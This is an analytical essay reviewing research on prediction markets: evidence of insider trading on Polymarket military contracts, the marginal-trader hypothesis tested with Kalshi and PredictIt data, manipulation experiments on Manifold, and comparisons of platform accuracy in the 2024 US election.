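The evidence on Taylor Swift's engagement is the weakest of the four. The user romanticpaul, who bought contracts on it just before the announcement, may have heard from a friend of the couple or may have believed the gossip.

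Outsiders can rarely trace trades on Polymarket to particular people. A report by the economic consultancy Brattle, *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info* (2026), suggests that this difficulty may attract insiders to the platform.

### Longshot bets on military action

Counting losing bets along with winning ones reduces the selection problem. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, does this in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) for every Polymarket market that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defines a longshot bet as at least $2,500 that one wallet spent within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 such bets it found, 14% won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military action and defense. Fairly priced longshots can't win more than 35% of the time in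 the long run, so the military ones were much too cheap.

Insider trading would explain this, but so would a few attacks that surprised most people. By Fan and colleagues' count, the February strike on Iran settled 18 contracts as YES, so everyone who had bought any of them cheaply won at the same time. The collective accepts a similar explanation for elections, where Trump's 2024 victory made many longshots pay. A 52% success rate is weaker evidence of insider trading if most winning bets depended on a handful of attacks.

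The collective also sorted political markets by who decides the outcome. Longshots won 27.6% of the time in markets where a small group decides, such as an army or a central bank, and 23.5% in markets where the public decides, as in elections. This difference is small, so the evidence for insiders comes mostly from the military markets.

Its evidence on wallets is harder to interpret. In markets whose outcome a small group decides, 18% of wallets won at least 90% of their longshot bets, compared with 11% in markets whose outcome the public decides. But a wallet that makes one longshot bet and wins has a perfect record, so perfect records are more common in markets where longshots win more often.

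The collective's evidence on timing has a similar flaw. In five of the six two-hour periods before military markets closed, more longshot bets won than lost. But a contract on a strike before a deadline closes early only if the strike happens, so every YES bet in the hours before an early close wins, including bets by people who had bought YES every day for a month. Counting back from the scheduled deadline instead of the actual close would avoid this problem.

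The collective's case study of the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites on June 21, 2025 is more persuasive. Polymarket had listed a separate contract for each day. Traders placed one longshot bet on a strike across the Thursday and Friday contracts, which paid nothing, and 19 across the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts, which paid. Those 19 bets were worth $164,292 in total and were concentrated in the hours before the attack. Eight wallets made $1.8 million between them, and four of these bought almost only winning contracts and held nearly all their contracts until the payout. A strike was no great surprise after weeks of rising tension, but the military had used decoy bombers to hide its timing.

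Contracts on a single day are especially attractive to someone who knows the date. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, YES cost an average of 10 cents for a particular day and 43 cents for a period longer than a week. At those prices, a correct $1,000 bet makes a profit of $9,000 on the single day and about $1,300 on the longer period.

In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective later tried to separate likely insiders from professional traders. It identified 152 wallets that bet on only one or two types of market, including military ones, and won at least 75% of their longshot bets. Together they made more than $8 million. More than half placed their first longshot bet within two days of joining Polymarket, which is consistent with joining to trade on secret information. Their average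 return of 132% is weaker evidence because the collective selected wallets that had won.

### Accounts that bet on one event

Gomez-Cram and colleagues, who devised the copying test, used different rules to look for one-time insiders. They flagged an account if its owner had opened it within seven days before an event, traded only on that event and stopped once it was settled. The owner also had to have traded at least $1,000 and made a profit of at least $1,000. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, 1,950 accounts met these rules. Their average profit was $15,013, for a total of about $29 million, and the median was $2,758.

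The new rules flagged three suspicious accounts in the Maduro case that the copying test had classed as lucky. The largest account's profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. But the researchers had used that case to motivate the rules, so it isn't an independent test of them.

Other traders behave the same way. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* lists newcomers attracted by a famous event, bots built for a single event, and accounts opened to collect promotional rewards. Suppose 4,000 newcomers each put $1,500 on an election at 50 cents and never came back. About 2,000 of them would win $1,500 and meet every rule, which is more than the whole list contains. The researchers haven't released the list, so nobody can compare it with later prosecutions.

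The list also excludes accounts that lost money. The flagged accounts' net buying strongly predicts how events turn out, but largely because an account had to make money to be flagged.

The flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did, according to crypto.news. Kyle's model would predict this if the rest of the market took their orders as a sign of information. The same result could also appear if they bet in thin markets, where any order moves the price further, or if public news moved the price their way while they were buying.

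The researchers conclude that these accounts can't explain why Polymarket's prices are accurate in general. Each account bet on only one event, so together they traded on at most 1,950 of the 98,906 events in the data, or about 2%. Their trading also didn't significantly reduce the average gap between prices and outcomes.

### How much of the move came before the news

An average over the whole platform could hide a large effect in the few markets where insiders do trade. *ForesightFlow* proposes a measure for single markets called the information leakage score:

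score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A score of 0 means the price just before the news was the same as the opening price, and a score of 1 means the whole move came before the news.

*Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) calculates the score for a $269 million contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. The contract opened at 25 cents and stood at 33.5 cents a minute before the estimated time of the first public reports of a special operations mission on April 3. Its final value was $1, so 8.5 cents of the 75-cent rise came before the reports, for a score of 0.11. The price had not moved in the previous two hours, which is evidence against a rush of insiders just before the news.

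After the news, the price fell to a tenth of a cent because traders doubted that the mission counted as entry under the contract's rules. Polymarket's settlement process later determined that it did. Anyone who read the rules correctly could have bought YES for almost nothing without secret information. Measuring the price an hour before settlement, instead of just before the news, would have given a score of −0.33.

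The score has proved hard to apply more widely. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, started with 12,708 markets on military action, regulation and company news and could compute it for only 88. Only 12 of those scores held up under small changes to the assumed time of the news. Of 32 markets from publicly reported episodes of suspected insider trading, only one qualified for a score. It was on the SEC's approval of Bitcoin funds and scored 0.012. Fourteen of the 32 didn't qualify because their questions used words like "strike" and "custody", which don't identify a single moment that a researcher can date.

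The typical score was negative in every group of markets, meaning that prices typically moved away from the eventual outcome before the event. Deadlines explain part of this. Suppose a contract on a ceasefire by June 30 opens at 40 cents and falls to 10 by June 28 because time is running out. If the ceasefire comes on June 29, the score is −30 / 60, or −0.5, even though no trader made a mistake. Nechepurenko corrected for this effect, which raised the score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 from −0.21 to about zero. The score for regulatory announcements stayed strongly negative.

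A high score doesn't show that anything leaked, because the score measures how early the price moved, regardless of who moved it. If a contract on an interest-rate decision opens at 50 cents and reaches 97 the day before the announcement, its score is 0.94, even if traders worked out the decision entirely from public statements. *ForesightFlow* treats a score near zero as normal for an efficient market without private information, but that would be true only if the public learned nothing useful before the news.

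### An hour's warning and a week's

The timing of a price move matters to anyone who uses the price as a forecast. Suppose a contract on a military strike opens at 17 cents, informed buying raises it to 40, and the strike then happens. The leakage score is 23 / 83, or 0.28, whether the buying comes an hour or a week before the news. The table compares these two cases over the final week. The error is the squared difference between the hourly price and the outcome, as in the Brier score.

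| | Price rises an hour before the news | Price rises a week before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage score since opening | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Leakage score for the last two hours only | 0.28 | 0 |
| Average error over the final week | 0.687 | 0.360 |
| Average error with no informed buying | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The late move improves the week's average forecast by 0.002 and the early move improves it by 0.329. Someone who checks the price once a day has a 1 in 24 chance of seeing the late move before the news, and would then have less than an hour to act on it. *ForesightFlow* suggests computing the score over windows from 30 minutes to seven days, which would distinguish the late move from the early one.

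Moving the price from 17 to 40 cents also helps only if the insiders are right often enough. Under the penalty formula for wrong prices, the true chance must be above 28.5%. A planned strike might not meet that threshold if commanders often cancel such plans.

Fan and colleagues' data suggest that many real price moves come late. Polymarket priced 56% of geopolitical events at 50 cents or more a day before the first report, 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. They caution that some of the late rise may come from earlier reports that their search missed. For military strikes, the median price a day before the first report was 32 cents.

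Insiders have good reasons to wait, because an operation can be called off and buying early gives other traders more time to notice and raise the price. Even those who buy early may not move the price much. The soldier in the Maduro case allegedly bought for a week at an average of about 7 cents, so for most of that time anyone watching the price would have seen little sign of what was coming. The leak about Jeff Bezos's Super Bowl plans was more useful to forecasters, because it moved Kalshi's price days before the game.

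An insider's bet could move prices more if other traders copy it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that large traders and bots bought heavily into positions that the suspicious wallets had taken first, around both the June 2025 and the February 2026 strikes on Iran. Fan and colleagues tested whether watching what particular accounts buy helps predict events. At midnight each day, they forecast whether an event would happen within one or three days, first from prices alone and then from prices plus recent net buying by new, large or skilled accounts. Adding the net buying barely improved the forecasts.

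Insiders may still contribute information. If their buying has already raised the price, the price reflects what they know, and the record of their trades provides no extra information. A reading at midnight also misses anyone who starts buying an hour before an attack the next morning.

An early, accurate price on a military contract can warn the target of an attack, a danger that a contract on inflation doesn't pose. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the collective, points out that foreign military and intelligence agencies can watch the same trades as the bots. An insider who bet early enough to give forecasters a week's warning would also give the target a week to prepare.

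## Whether changing the mix of bettors changes the price

A market can forecast well even when most of its traders are biased, if a few well-informed traders set the price. Economists call this the marginal-trader hypothesis, after the trader whose order sets the price at a given moment. Robert Forsythe and three colleagues proposed it in 1992 to explain why an election market at the University of Iowa was accurate even though only members of the university could trade in it. The average participant showed well-known biases, but a small group of active, less biased traders placed the orders that set the price.

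The hypothesis implies that adding casual bettors should hardly move the price, while a rule that restricts the active minority should make it less accurate. Trading records can show whether the biased customers and the price-setters are different people, but learning how the mix affects the price requires a change in who trades or what they trade. Researchers have staged or found several such changes.

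### Kalshi's customers in the 2024 election

Iowa's market was too small to settle the question. Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf ran a much larger test in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They used anonymized trades, supplied by Kalshi, on the exchange's election contracts from their first listing on October 4, 2024, to election day. Kalshi had an interest in the result because critics had argued that prediction-market prices reflected bettors' politics. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without Kalshi's help.

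The critics were right that the bettors didn't resemble voters. Men made up 86% of Kalshi's election customers and did 97% of the trading. Just over half of the customers were under 30, compared with a fifth of citizens old enough to vote. But the money came mostly from Democratic areas. Weighted by dollars traded, customers' home areas had voted 28% Republican on average. If the market price had followed the politics of those areas, it would have favored Harris, but if it had followed the vote among men, it would have favored Trump, who won them by 55% to 43%.

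The table groups customers by how often they traded. The last column covers all election contracts that clearly favor one party. It shows how much more of their money customers put on Republican outcomes in areas where Trump won more than 75% of the two-party vote than in areas where he won less than 25%.

| Trades per customer | Share of customers | Money on Trump, two main contracts | Return per dollar traded, after fees | Extra money on Republicans in Republican areas |
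|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 27% | −56% | 31 points |
| 2–10 | 57% | 56% | −10% | 37 points |
| 11–100 | 24% | 59% | −10% | 7 points |
| 101–5,000 | 5% | 68% | −2% | −2.5 points, with the row below |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 64% | +1.5% | |

Customers who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost heavily. Crane and Strumpf liken such a trade to a vote cast with money, but they accept that some of them may just have wanted the longer odds. Whatever their motives, these customers accounted for only 2% of the money spent on the two main contracts.

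The groups in the other rows lean less Republican than their percentages suggest. Trump contracts averaged about 57 cents on Kalshi that month. At that price, each new pair of contracts takes 57 cents from a Trump backer and 43 cents from a Harris backer, so a group that leaned neither way would have about 57% of its money on Trump. Customers with 2 to 100 trades were close to that, and the heaviest traders were about seven points above it.

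Among people who traded little, the politics of the area where they lived strongly predicted their bets. Customers with two to ten trades put 76% of their money on Republican outcomes if they lived in strongly Republican areas, and 39% if they lived in strongly Democratic ones. Among customers with more than 100 trades, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, as the marginal-trader hypothesis predicts.

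Crane and Strumpf also give a rough formula for the bias that an unrepresentative crowd can cause:

bias in the price ≈ k × ρ × Δ

Here Δ is the gap between the average politics of traders, weighted by the money they bet, and the politics of the average voter; ρ is how strongly a trader's politics affects his forecast; and k is how much the forecast changes when the expected vote changes. Even if the traders are very unrepresentative, so that Δ is large, the price will still be right if ρ is zero for those with the money.

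The estimate of ρ comes from the link between customers' home areas and their bets. Among casual customers, those with ten trades or fewer, living in an area ten points more Republican was associated with putting about five points more of their money on Republican contracts. Among heavy traders, those with more than 100 trades, the difference was 0.8 points, with a margin of error from −0.3 to 2.4. The heavy traders' money came from areas 22.6 points less Republican than the country. At the casual customers' rate, that would have lowered the share of heavy traders' money on Republican contracts by about 11 points. At the heavy traders' own rate, it lowered the share by less than 2 points, or about 5 at the top of the margin of error. Politics may therefore still have a small effect on the traders who set the price.

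Trading heavily may not make people less partisan, either. Most of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held both sides of a contract, and a market maker with equal amounts of YES and NO shows no partisan lean, whatever his politics. Among heavy traders who bet mainly on one side, those in strongly Republican areas still put a larger share of their money on Republican outcomes than those in strongly Democratic areas, by 20 percentage points. The partisan lean disappears from the total because most of the active money belongs to people who trade on price movements rather than back a candidate.

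It is also unclear how much of the money came from active traders. Crane and Strumpf attribute 93% of the volume to customers with more than 100 trades, but these customers made only 55% of the purchases, by value, in the two main presidential contracts. The 93% includes sales, and active traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, though that alone hardly explains the gap. If the price were an average of opinions weighted by money, customers with 100 trades or fewer could have had nearly half the influence on it. They did little visible harm partly because most of them, taken together, favored neither side.

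### An $850 limit

The hypothesis requires the active minority to have enough money to outweigh everyone else. In 2016 PredictIt limited each person's investment in a contract to $850, so a professional could stake no more than a keen amateur. PredictIt's operator gave Crane and Strumpf records of the 962 people who traded in its market on Trump against Clinton, including the registered party of some of them. Trump shares made up 58% of the shares bought by registered Republicans and 36% of those bought by registered Democrats.

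Crane and Strumpf say this 22-point gap is several times larger than the gaps they infer for Kalshi. That is true of a measure that includes people in politically mixed areas, where home address is a poor guide to party. Between strongly Republican and strongly Democratic areas, Kalshi's casual customers differed by 31 to 37 points, more than the gap on PredictIt. The better contrast is that Kalshi's casual customers, unlike PredictIt's, traded alongside people with far more money.

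The PredictIt evidence is limited in other ways. Only 239 of the 962 traders had registered with a major party, and the other 723 bet about as much on Trump as the registered Republicans did. People who had donated to Clinton's campaign bought more Trump shares than similar traders who hadn't, apparently as insurance against her losing. The market price implied a 22% chance of a Trump victory the day before he won.

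PredictIt also gave Trump a lower chance in 2024 than exchanges without such a limit. Its price for him averaged 53% over the final month, compared with 57% to 60% on the others, and its forecasts were less accurate. This is what one would expect if the limit kept profit-seekers from buying as many Trump contracts as they wanted.

But PredictIt also charged 10% of the profit on every winning position. *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets* (Sethi, 2016) shows how that fee keeps inconsistent prices in place. Suppose the YES prices of three outcomes, only one of which can happen, add up to $1.04. Without fees, a trader who bet against all three would be certain to make 4 cents. In Sethi's example, the worst case is that a long shot wins, and the trader loses 95 cents on one bet and gains 99 cents on the other two. The fee on the gains is about 10 cents, so the trader loses about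 6 cents overall. Nobody therefore has a reason to correct the prices, however much they may invest.

Iowa's limit is lower than PredictIt's, yet PredictIt's prices in the 2016 election were much further out of line, which suggests that the limit was not the main cause of that error. PredictIt's limit has been higher, at $3,500, since 2025, which may help show whether the limit or the fee matters more. If its prices moved closer to other exchanges' while its fee stayed the same, the limit would be the likelier cause.

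### What one winner can't show

Trump's victory largely determined the 2024 profit figures. Customers who made a single trade paid an average of 44 cents per contract and won 27.5% of the time. If Harris had won, the same bets would have won 72.5% of the time, and this group would have had the best results in the table instead of the worst. The heaviest traders paid an average of 52 cents and won 51% of the time, which would have been 49% if Harris had won. Their results hardly depended on who won, so the prices they paid look fair. The heavy traders who bet mainly on one side are harder to judge. They paid 51 cents and won 60% of the time, which may reflect skill or a single correct guess about the election.

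The finding about home politics is more reliable because it is based on how people bet, not on the election result. But it covers only one month and one pair of candidates. And because the heavy traders may have copied their prices from other sites, the data can't show that they produced the forecast, only that Kalshi's partisans didn't distort the price.

Less detailed evidence from other elections supports the same conclusion. Crane and Strumpf cite a study by Eric Zitzewitz of election betting from 1880 to 2025, which found no sign that bettors overpriced candidates of the left or the right. Zitzewitz couldn't identify traders, so he can't explain this result.

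Crane and Strumpf looked up 80 people whom New York newspapers had named as bettors on the 1900 presidential election. All were men, and 44% were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6% of the city's men. Their median age was 41, compared with 22 for the city's males. The favorite in New York's betting markets won every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940. Middle-aged brokers and young men betting on their phones can apparently both produce good prices. However, the newspapers named people who bet heavily, and nobody knows how the smaller bettors behaved.

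### Trades meant to move the price

Politicians have long bet on themselves in the hope of looking more likely to win. These bets are a clear example of trading that carries no information about the outcome, so economists have studied whether the tactic works.

In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some participants a reason to push the price up. Those participants made higher offers, and the others responded by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. The market was as accurate as it had been without the manipulators.

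Hanson and Oprea argued in a 2009 paper that a manipulator can improve a forecast. They used a version of Kyle's model in which one trader wants the price to be at a certain level and the others don't know which level. The market makers correct the price for the manipulation they expect. The part they can't predict has the same effect as additional casual betting. It raises the profits of anyone who knows the contract's value, so more people learn that value.

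In the earlier example, where information cost $300 and casual orders had a typical size of 10,000 contracts, two people bought the information and the price removed two thirds of the uncertainty. If a manipulator adds unpredictable orders with a typical size of about 17,300, the combined orders have a typical size of 20,000, because variances add. Four people then buy the information, and the price removes four fifths of the uncertainty, with the manipulator's trading losses paying for the improvement. As with extra casual betting, the forecast improves only if more people can get the information and afford to trade on it.

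Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used real markets on Manifold to test whether enough people step in. They object that laboratory markets usually consist of a few groups of students betting on abstract things such as the number of balls in an urn. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose whether to buy YES until the price had risen five points, buy NO until it had fallen five points, or do nothing. They left out markets with fewer than ten traders and any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by that much.

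| Time after the trades | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Prices had recovered a quarter of the push after a week and less than half after two months. They recovered faster in busy markets. In a week, prices recovered 33% of the push in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. In markets that had traded within the previous day they recovered about half, compared with about a fifth in the rest. Prices also recovered faster where the same question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site, which gave traders another estimate to consult. Some of these differences are only weakly significant, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

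Rasooly and Rozzi use a model to explain why the effect lasts. Eleven traders have equal money and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. Traders who think the price is too high buy more NO and those who think it is too low buy less YES, so the price falls. But because each trader dislikes risk and limits how much they bet against the push, the price falls only about 40% of the way back to 50 cents. With 61 traders, it recovers more. If the traders also treat the new price as evidence about the event, it recovers less, and if they take it entirely at face value, it doesn't recover at all.

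The insider in Kyle's model would eventually have traded the price back to the contract's value. The slow recovery on Manifold therefore suggests that few people in these markets had a firm estimate and were willing to trade on it.

Manifold's currency had little cash value during the main experiment, although customers could use it to direct donations to charity. When Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that customers could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of them, pushing prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72 per push. Prices again recovered only partly over six days. Among markets with recent trading, the recovery was similar to that in the main experiment.

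These results contradict much of the earlier literature, which held that other traders would quickly undo any manipulation. Crane and Strumpf made that argument themselves, with two colleagues, in a 2022 comment to the CFTC. The earlier field evidence came from different settings. The economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and canceled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. A horse race is over in an afternoon, and bettors have seen many similar races, so they agree more on what the odds should be.

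How much this matters depends on how the price is used. A price that is still 3.75 points off after a week, which is half the gap between the two groups, adds only 0.0014 to the Brier score. But a $2 bet that moves the price by a few points is enough to make a headline name the wrong favorite when the real one is at 48%. Nobody has run the experiment in a market with hundreds of millions of dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price change of the same size might last longer there, because reversing it would cost more and because other traders would take a very expensive bet as a sign that the bettor knows something.

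### Two very rich bettors

Two elections have accidentally come close to testing whether the mix of bettors changes the price. One was the 2012 presidential race. In its last two weeks, a single trader on Intrade supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who found the trader in the exchange's records, thought manipulation was a possible motive. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, they concluded that the price leaned toward the views of the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed ones.

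In October 2024 a French trader used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. Sethi suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that the high price was probably the result of manipulation, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive came out. The trader thought ordinary polls understated Trump's support, and he had paid for his own polls, which asked people how their neighbors would vote. These polls gave him information that nobody else had, so he was an informed trader in the sense used here, even though he had no secret information from the campaign.

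The orders alone don't distinguish the Intrade trader from the French trader. Each bought one side in quantities that no casual bettor could match, and a market maker who had raised the price for both would have been right about only one of them. A market without position caps is exposed to this kind of mistake, but an $850 limit would have kept out the information in the French trader's polls along with the Intrade trader's error.

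Prices on other betting sites give some idea of how far the French trader moved Polymarket's. Over the last month of the campaign, Trump's chance of winning averaged 59.5% on Polymarket. The average was 2.4 points lower on Kalshi, and one to two points lower on Betfair and at the British bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap the French trader's purchases caused. The gap could overstate his effect, since the sites had different customers and fees. It could also understate his effect, because traders who compare sites would have raised Trump's price on the others as it rose on Polymarket.

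### Newcomers after big news

Big news brings in people who don't normally trade, changing the mix of bettors within minutes. If these newcomers distort prices, a price jump that occurs as many of them arrive should tend to reverse.

*Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) examines three such moments in the 2024 election, using 3.7 million Polymarket trades by about 232,000 wallets. It measures the price of a Trump victory from two hours before each event to four hours after.

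| Event | Largest move in Trump's price | Left after four hours | Surge of new traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate, June 27 | up 11 cents | up 2 cents | No |
| Assassination attempt, July 13 | up 11 cents | most of the rise | Yes |
| Biden's withdrawal, July 21 | down 4 cents | down 2 cents | Yes |

The price jump after the debate, when few new people arrived, later reversed, while the jump that came with a rush of new people lasted. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if newcomers caused short-lived jumps. After all three events, the most active existing traders did much of the extra trading. People who had bet against Trump were especially likely to trade and to switch sides, which suggests that some of the first reaction came from traders rushing to limit their losses.

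Three events are too few to establish a rule, and none of them happened in isolation. Elon Musk endorsed Trump 34 minutes after the assassination attempt, which may have helped keep the price up. Biden endorsed Kamala Harris 27 minutes after he withdrew, and traders had been raising her price for weeks before he did, so it already reflected part of the news. A lasting price change also isn't necessarily correct, because it shows only that nobody with enough money to reverse it disagreed.

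Alasdair Brown, James Reade and Leighton Vaughan Williams found more support for the worry about newcomers in a 2019 study of Intrade prices around the release of opinion polls. Trading rose as soon as a poll came out, but many of the traders were inexperienced, and prices became less accurate. Accuracy recovered only as experienced traders arrived over the next few hours, which fits both the marginal trader hypothesis and the debate-night reversal. A price shortly after big news may therefore be less accurate than the one before it.

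### More people, or better ones

The best evidence on how the number of bettors affects accuracy is still Brown and Yang's tennis study, in which prices became less accurate when football drew bettors away. They used 13 million Betfair prices from 271 matches at the Queen's Club tournament between 2008 and 2013. In the three years when a World Cup or European Championship was on or about to begin, trades were 18% less frequent before the tennis matches and 15% less frequent during them. The average bet was about the same size. Prices were less accurate both before and during play.

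Top players took part about equally often in years with and without football, which suggests that the difference didn't come from matches that were easier to predict in the years without it. But the comparison covers only three tournaments against three others, so one unusual summer could account for much of the difference. It also can't show whether football drew away casual bettors or informed ones, some of whom travel to matches to bet on each point before television viewers see it.

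Other research on sports betting is less favorable to large crowds. Brown and Yang cite two studies that found a stronger longshot bias in high-profile tournaments, where more people bet. Another study found that when trading became cheaper and easier, prices became less accurate for weekend football matches but not for weekday ones. Weekend matches probably attract more casual bettors. These findings don't refute the Queen's Club study, because the studies compare different events or examine a change in trading costs rather than in the number of traders. But they suggest that the effect of adding bettors depends on who they are.

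*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares crowds of elite and ordinary forecasters. The data come from a forecasting tournament, mostly about world affairs, that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. After each season the organizers selected the most accurate 2% of forecasters. In the fourth season some of these elite forecasters traded in a market of their own, while others worked in teams that stated probabilities, which the researchers then combined. Ordinary forecasters did the same in crowds about three times as large.

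The small elite crowds were more accurate in both markets and polls. Markets and polls were about equally accurate, so choosing better people mattered much more than choosing the method. People who had earned their elite status by making money in a market did as well in later polls as those who had earned it in polls. Below the elite, however, a trader's earnings in one season predicted the next season's results less reliably than a forecaster's accuracy score did, probably because one large bet can decide a whole season's earnings.

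This looks awkward for the idea that markets need casual bettors, since the elite market had none. But it had a different source of money. Its prices came from an automated market maker that uses a formula by Hanson. After traders have bought a net q YES contracts, the formula sets the price at

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−q/b))

where b is a number the sponsor chooses. With b at 1,000 contracts, a trader who pushes the price from 50 to 80 cents buys 1,386 contracts for $916, and makes $470 if the event happens. The sponsor can never lose more than b × ln 2, or $693. Informed traders can therefore profit even if nobody ignorant takes the other side, because the sponsor pays for the forecast. On Kalshi, which pays nobody to be right, that money has to come from other customers.

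The formula also helps when traders are scarce. In a separate comparison with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that a market using it was more accurate than one with an ordinary order book, especially on questions that attracted few traders. But a market with a formula still needs informed people. Manifold uses a similar formula, and in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, the false prices they introduced there lasted for weeks because too few traders corrected them.

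### Markets where everyone is an insider

Some companies run internal markets on questions such as whether a product will launch on time, and usually let only employees trade. Every participant may know something that the public doesn't. In a 2015 paper, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed firm. The markets' forecasts were generally more accurate than those of the firms' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower.

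Insiders at Google and Ford were still too optimistic about their own company, much as fans are about their team. More experienced traders and those with better records bet against this optimism, and the markets improved over time as weaker traders dropped out. This is what the marginal-trader hypothesis predicts, here among people who all have inside knowledge. It also suggests that having private information doesn't make someone an unbiased judge of it.

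Company markets don't show what would happen if a public exchange let insiders bet. The employer owns the information, wants the forecast and pays the prizes, so no outsider loses money to the staff, and market makers don't need to offer worse prices to protect themselves. A company also asks questions that many employees can each partly answer, whereas in the Manifold markets that Chen and colleagues studied, mainly the person with the goal knew how it was going.

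## Regulated and unregulated platforms compared on accuracy

The most quoted comparison of platforms is *Prediction Markets?* (2025), in which Clinton and Huang of Vanderbilt University examined more than 2,500 political markets on four platforms during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets were beating chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of those on Polymarket, the biggest platform. Kalshi was the only one of the three with a full federal licence at the time, so the ranking doesn't follow regulation. Platforms with lower position caps ranked higher, from PredictIt with a cap of $850 to Polymarket with none.

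### What it means to beat chance

*The perils of election prediction markets* (Good Authority, 2025) explains that, under this measure, a market beats chance if its price gave the eventual outcome a probability above 50%. A winning contract that traded at 51 cents therefore counts the same as one that traded at 99 cents.

This kind of score depends heavily on which questions a platform lists. Two perfectly calibrated platforms can score differently if one lists more contracts on near-certain events and the other lists more on close ones.

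| | Contracts at 95 cents | Contracts at 55 cents | Favored side wins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 80 | 20 | 87% | 0.088 |
| Platform B | 20 | 80 | 63% | 0.208 |

The two platforms are 24 points apart, nearly as far apart as PredictIt and Polymarket, but neither has made a mistake. Their Brier scores differ for the same reason.

The platforms listed different questions in 2024. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered more of what Clinton and Huang call niche events, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. These were the least accurate markets. After Clinton and Huang controlled for market type, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, according to Good Authority. PredictIt was still more accurate than both. But a category such as "who will win" includes safe seats as well as toss-ups,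 so some of PredictIt's remaining lead could come from easier questions.

Jack Such, who handles Kalshi's media relations, objected to the measure. He told DL News (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*) that the right test is calibration, and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that test. He is right that a 78% success rate needn't be bad, as platform B shows. But calibration over the whole exchange is weak evidence of accuracy on politics, where Le found Kalshi's prices off by an average of 11.7 points.

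### Prices that didn't move together

Clinton told DL News that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He was more interested in the presidential market, where the platforms priced the same outcome differently and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. He concluded that traders were reacting more to each other than to political news.

The evidence for this is mixed. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract didn't add up to $1, so in principle a trader could have made a riskless profit, though it was often tiny. Over the final month, Trump's chance averaged 53% on PredictIt and 59.5% on Polymarket. A trader who bought Trump at 53 cents on PredictIt and Harris at 40.5 cents on Polymarket would have paid 93.5 cents for a guaranteed $1 before fees. If Trump won, PredictIt would take 10% of the 47-cent gain, leaving a profit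 of 1.8 cents. PredictIt's $850 cap allowed about 1,600 contracts, for a total profit of $29. The actual profit would have been smaller, because Crane and Strumpf scaled the PredictIt prices down to add up to $1, and a real buyer paid more than 53 cents.

Clinton and Huang also found negative serial correlation in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, meaning a price rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. They interpret this as overreaction. But if the 58% counts every market with a correlation below zero, it is weak evidence, because about half of all markets would fall below zero by chance.

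Their finding about daily changes is harder to dismiss, but it also has an innocent explanation. Kalshi's price for Trump stayed between 49 and 58 cents all month, and it moved in whole cents while Polymarket's moved in tenths. When the news on most days should move the price by less than a cent, rounding and small random trades can hide a common movement. This fits Crane and Strumpf's observation that the two prices tracked each other closely over the month.

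DL News also reports that contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and a Republican win by 6 to 7 points sometimes rose together, although only one of them could pay. Both prices can rise without any error if traders start to doubt that the race will be close.

### Scores on the same contracts

Crane and Strumpf avoid the problem of comparing forecasts on different questions by scoring forecasters on the same contests over the same days, from October 7 to November 5, 2024. The table shows average daily Brier scores, where lower is better. The last three rows show forecasting models that rely on polls.

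| | President | 7 battleground states | All 56 state and district contests | 19 Senate races | 9 governor races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.046 | 0.108 | – | – |
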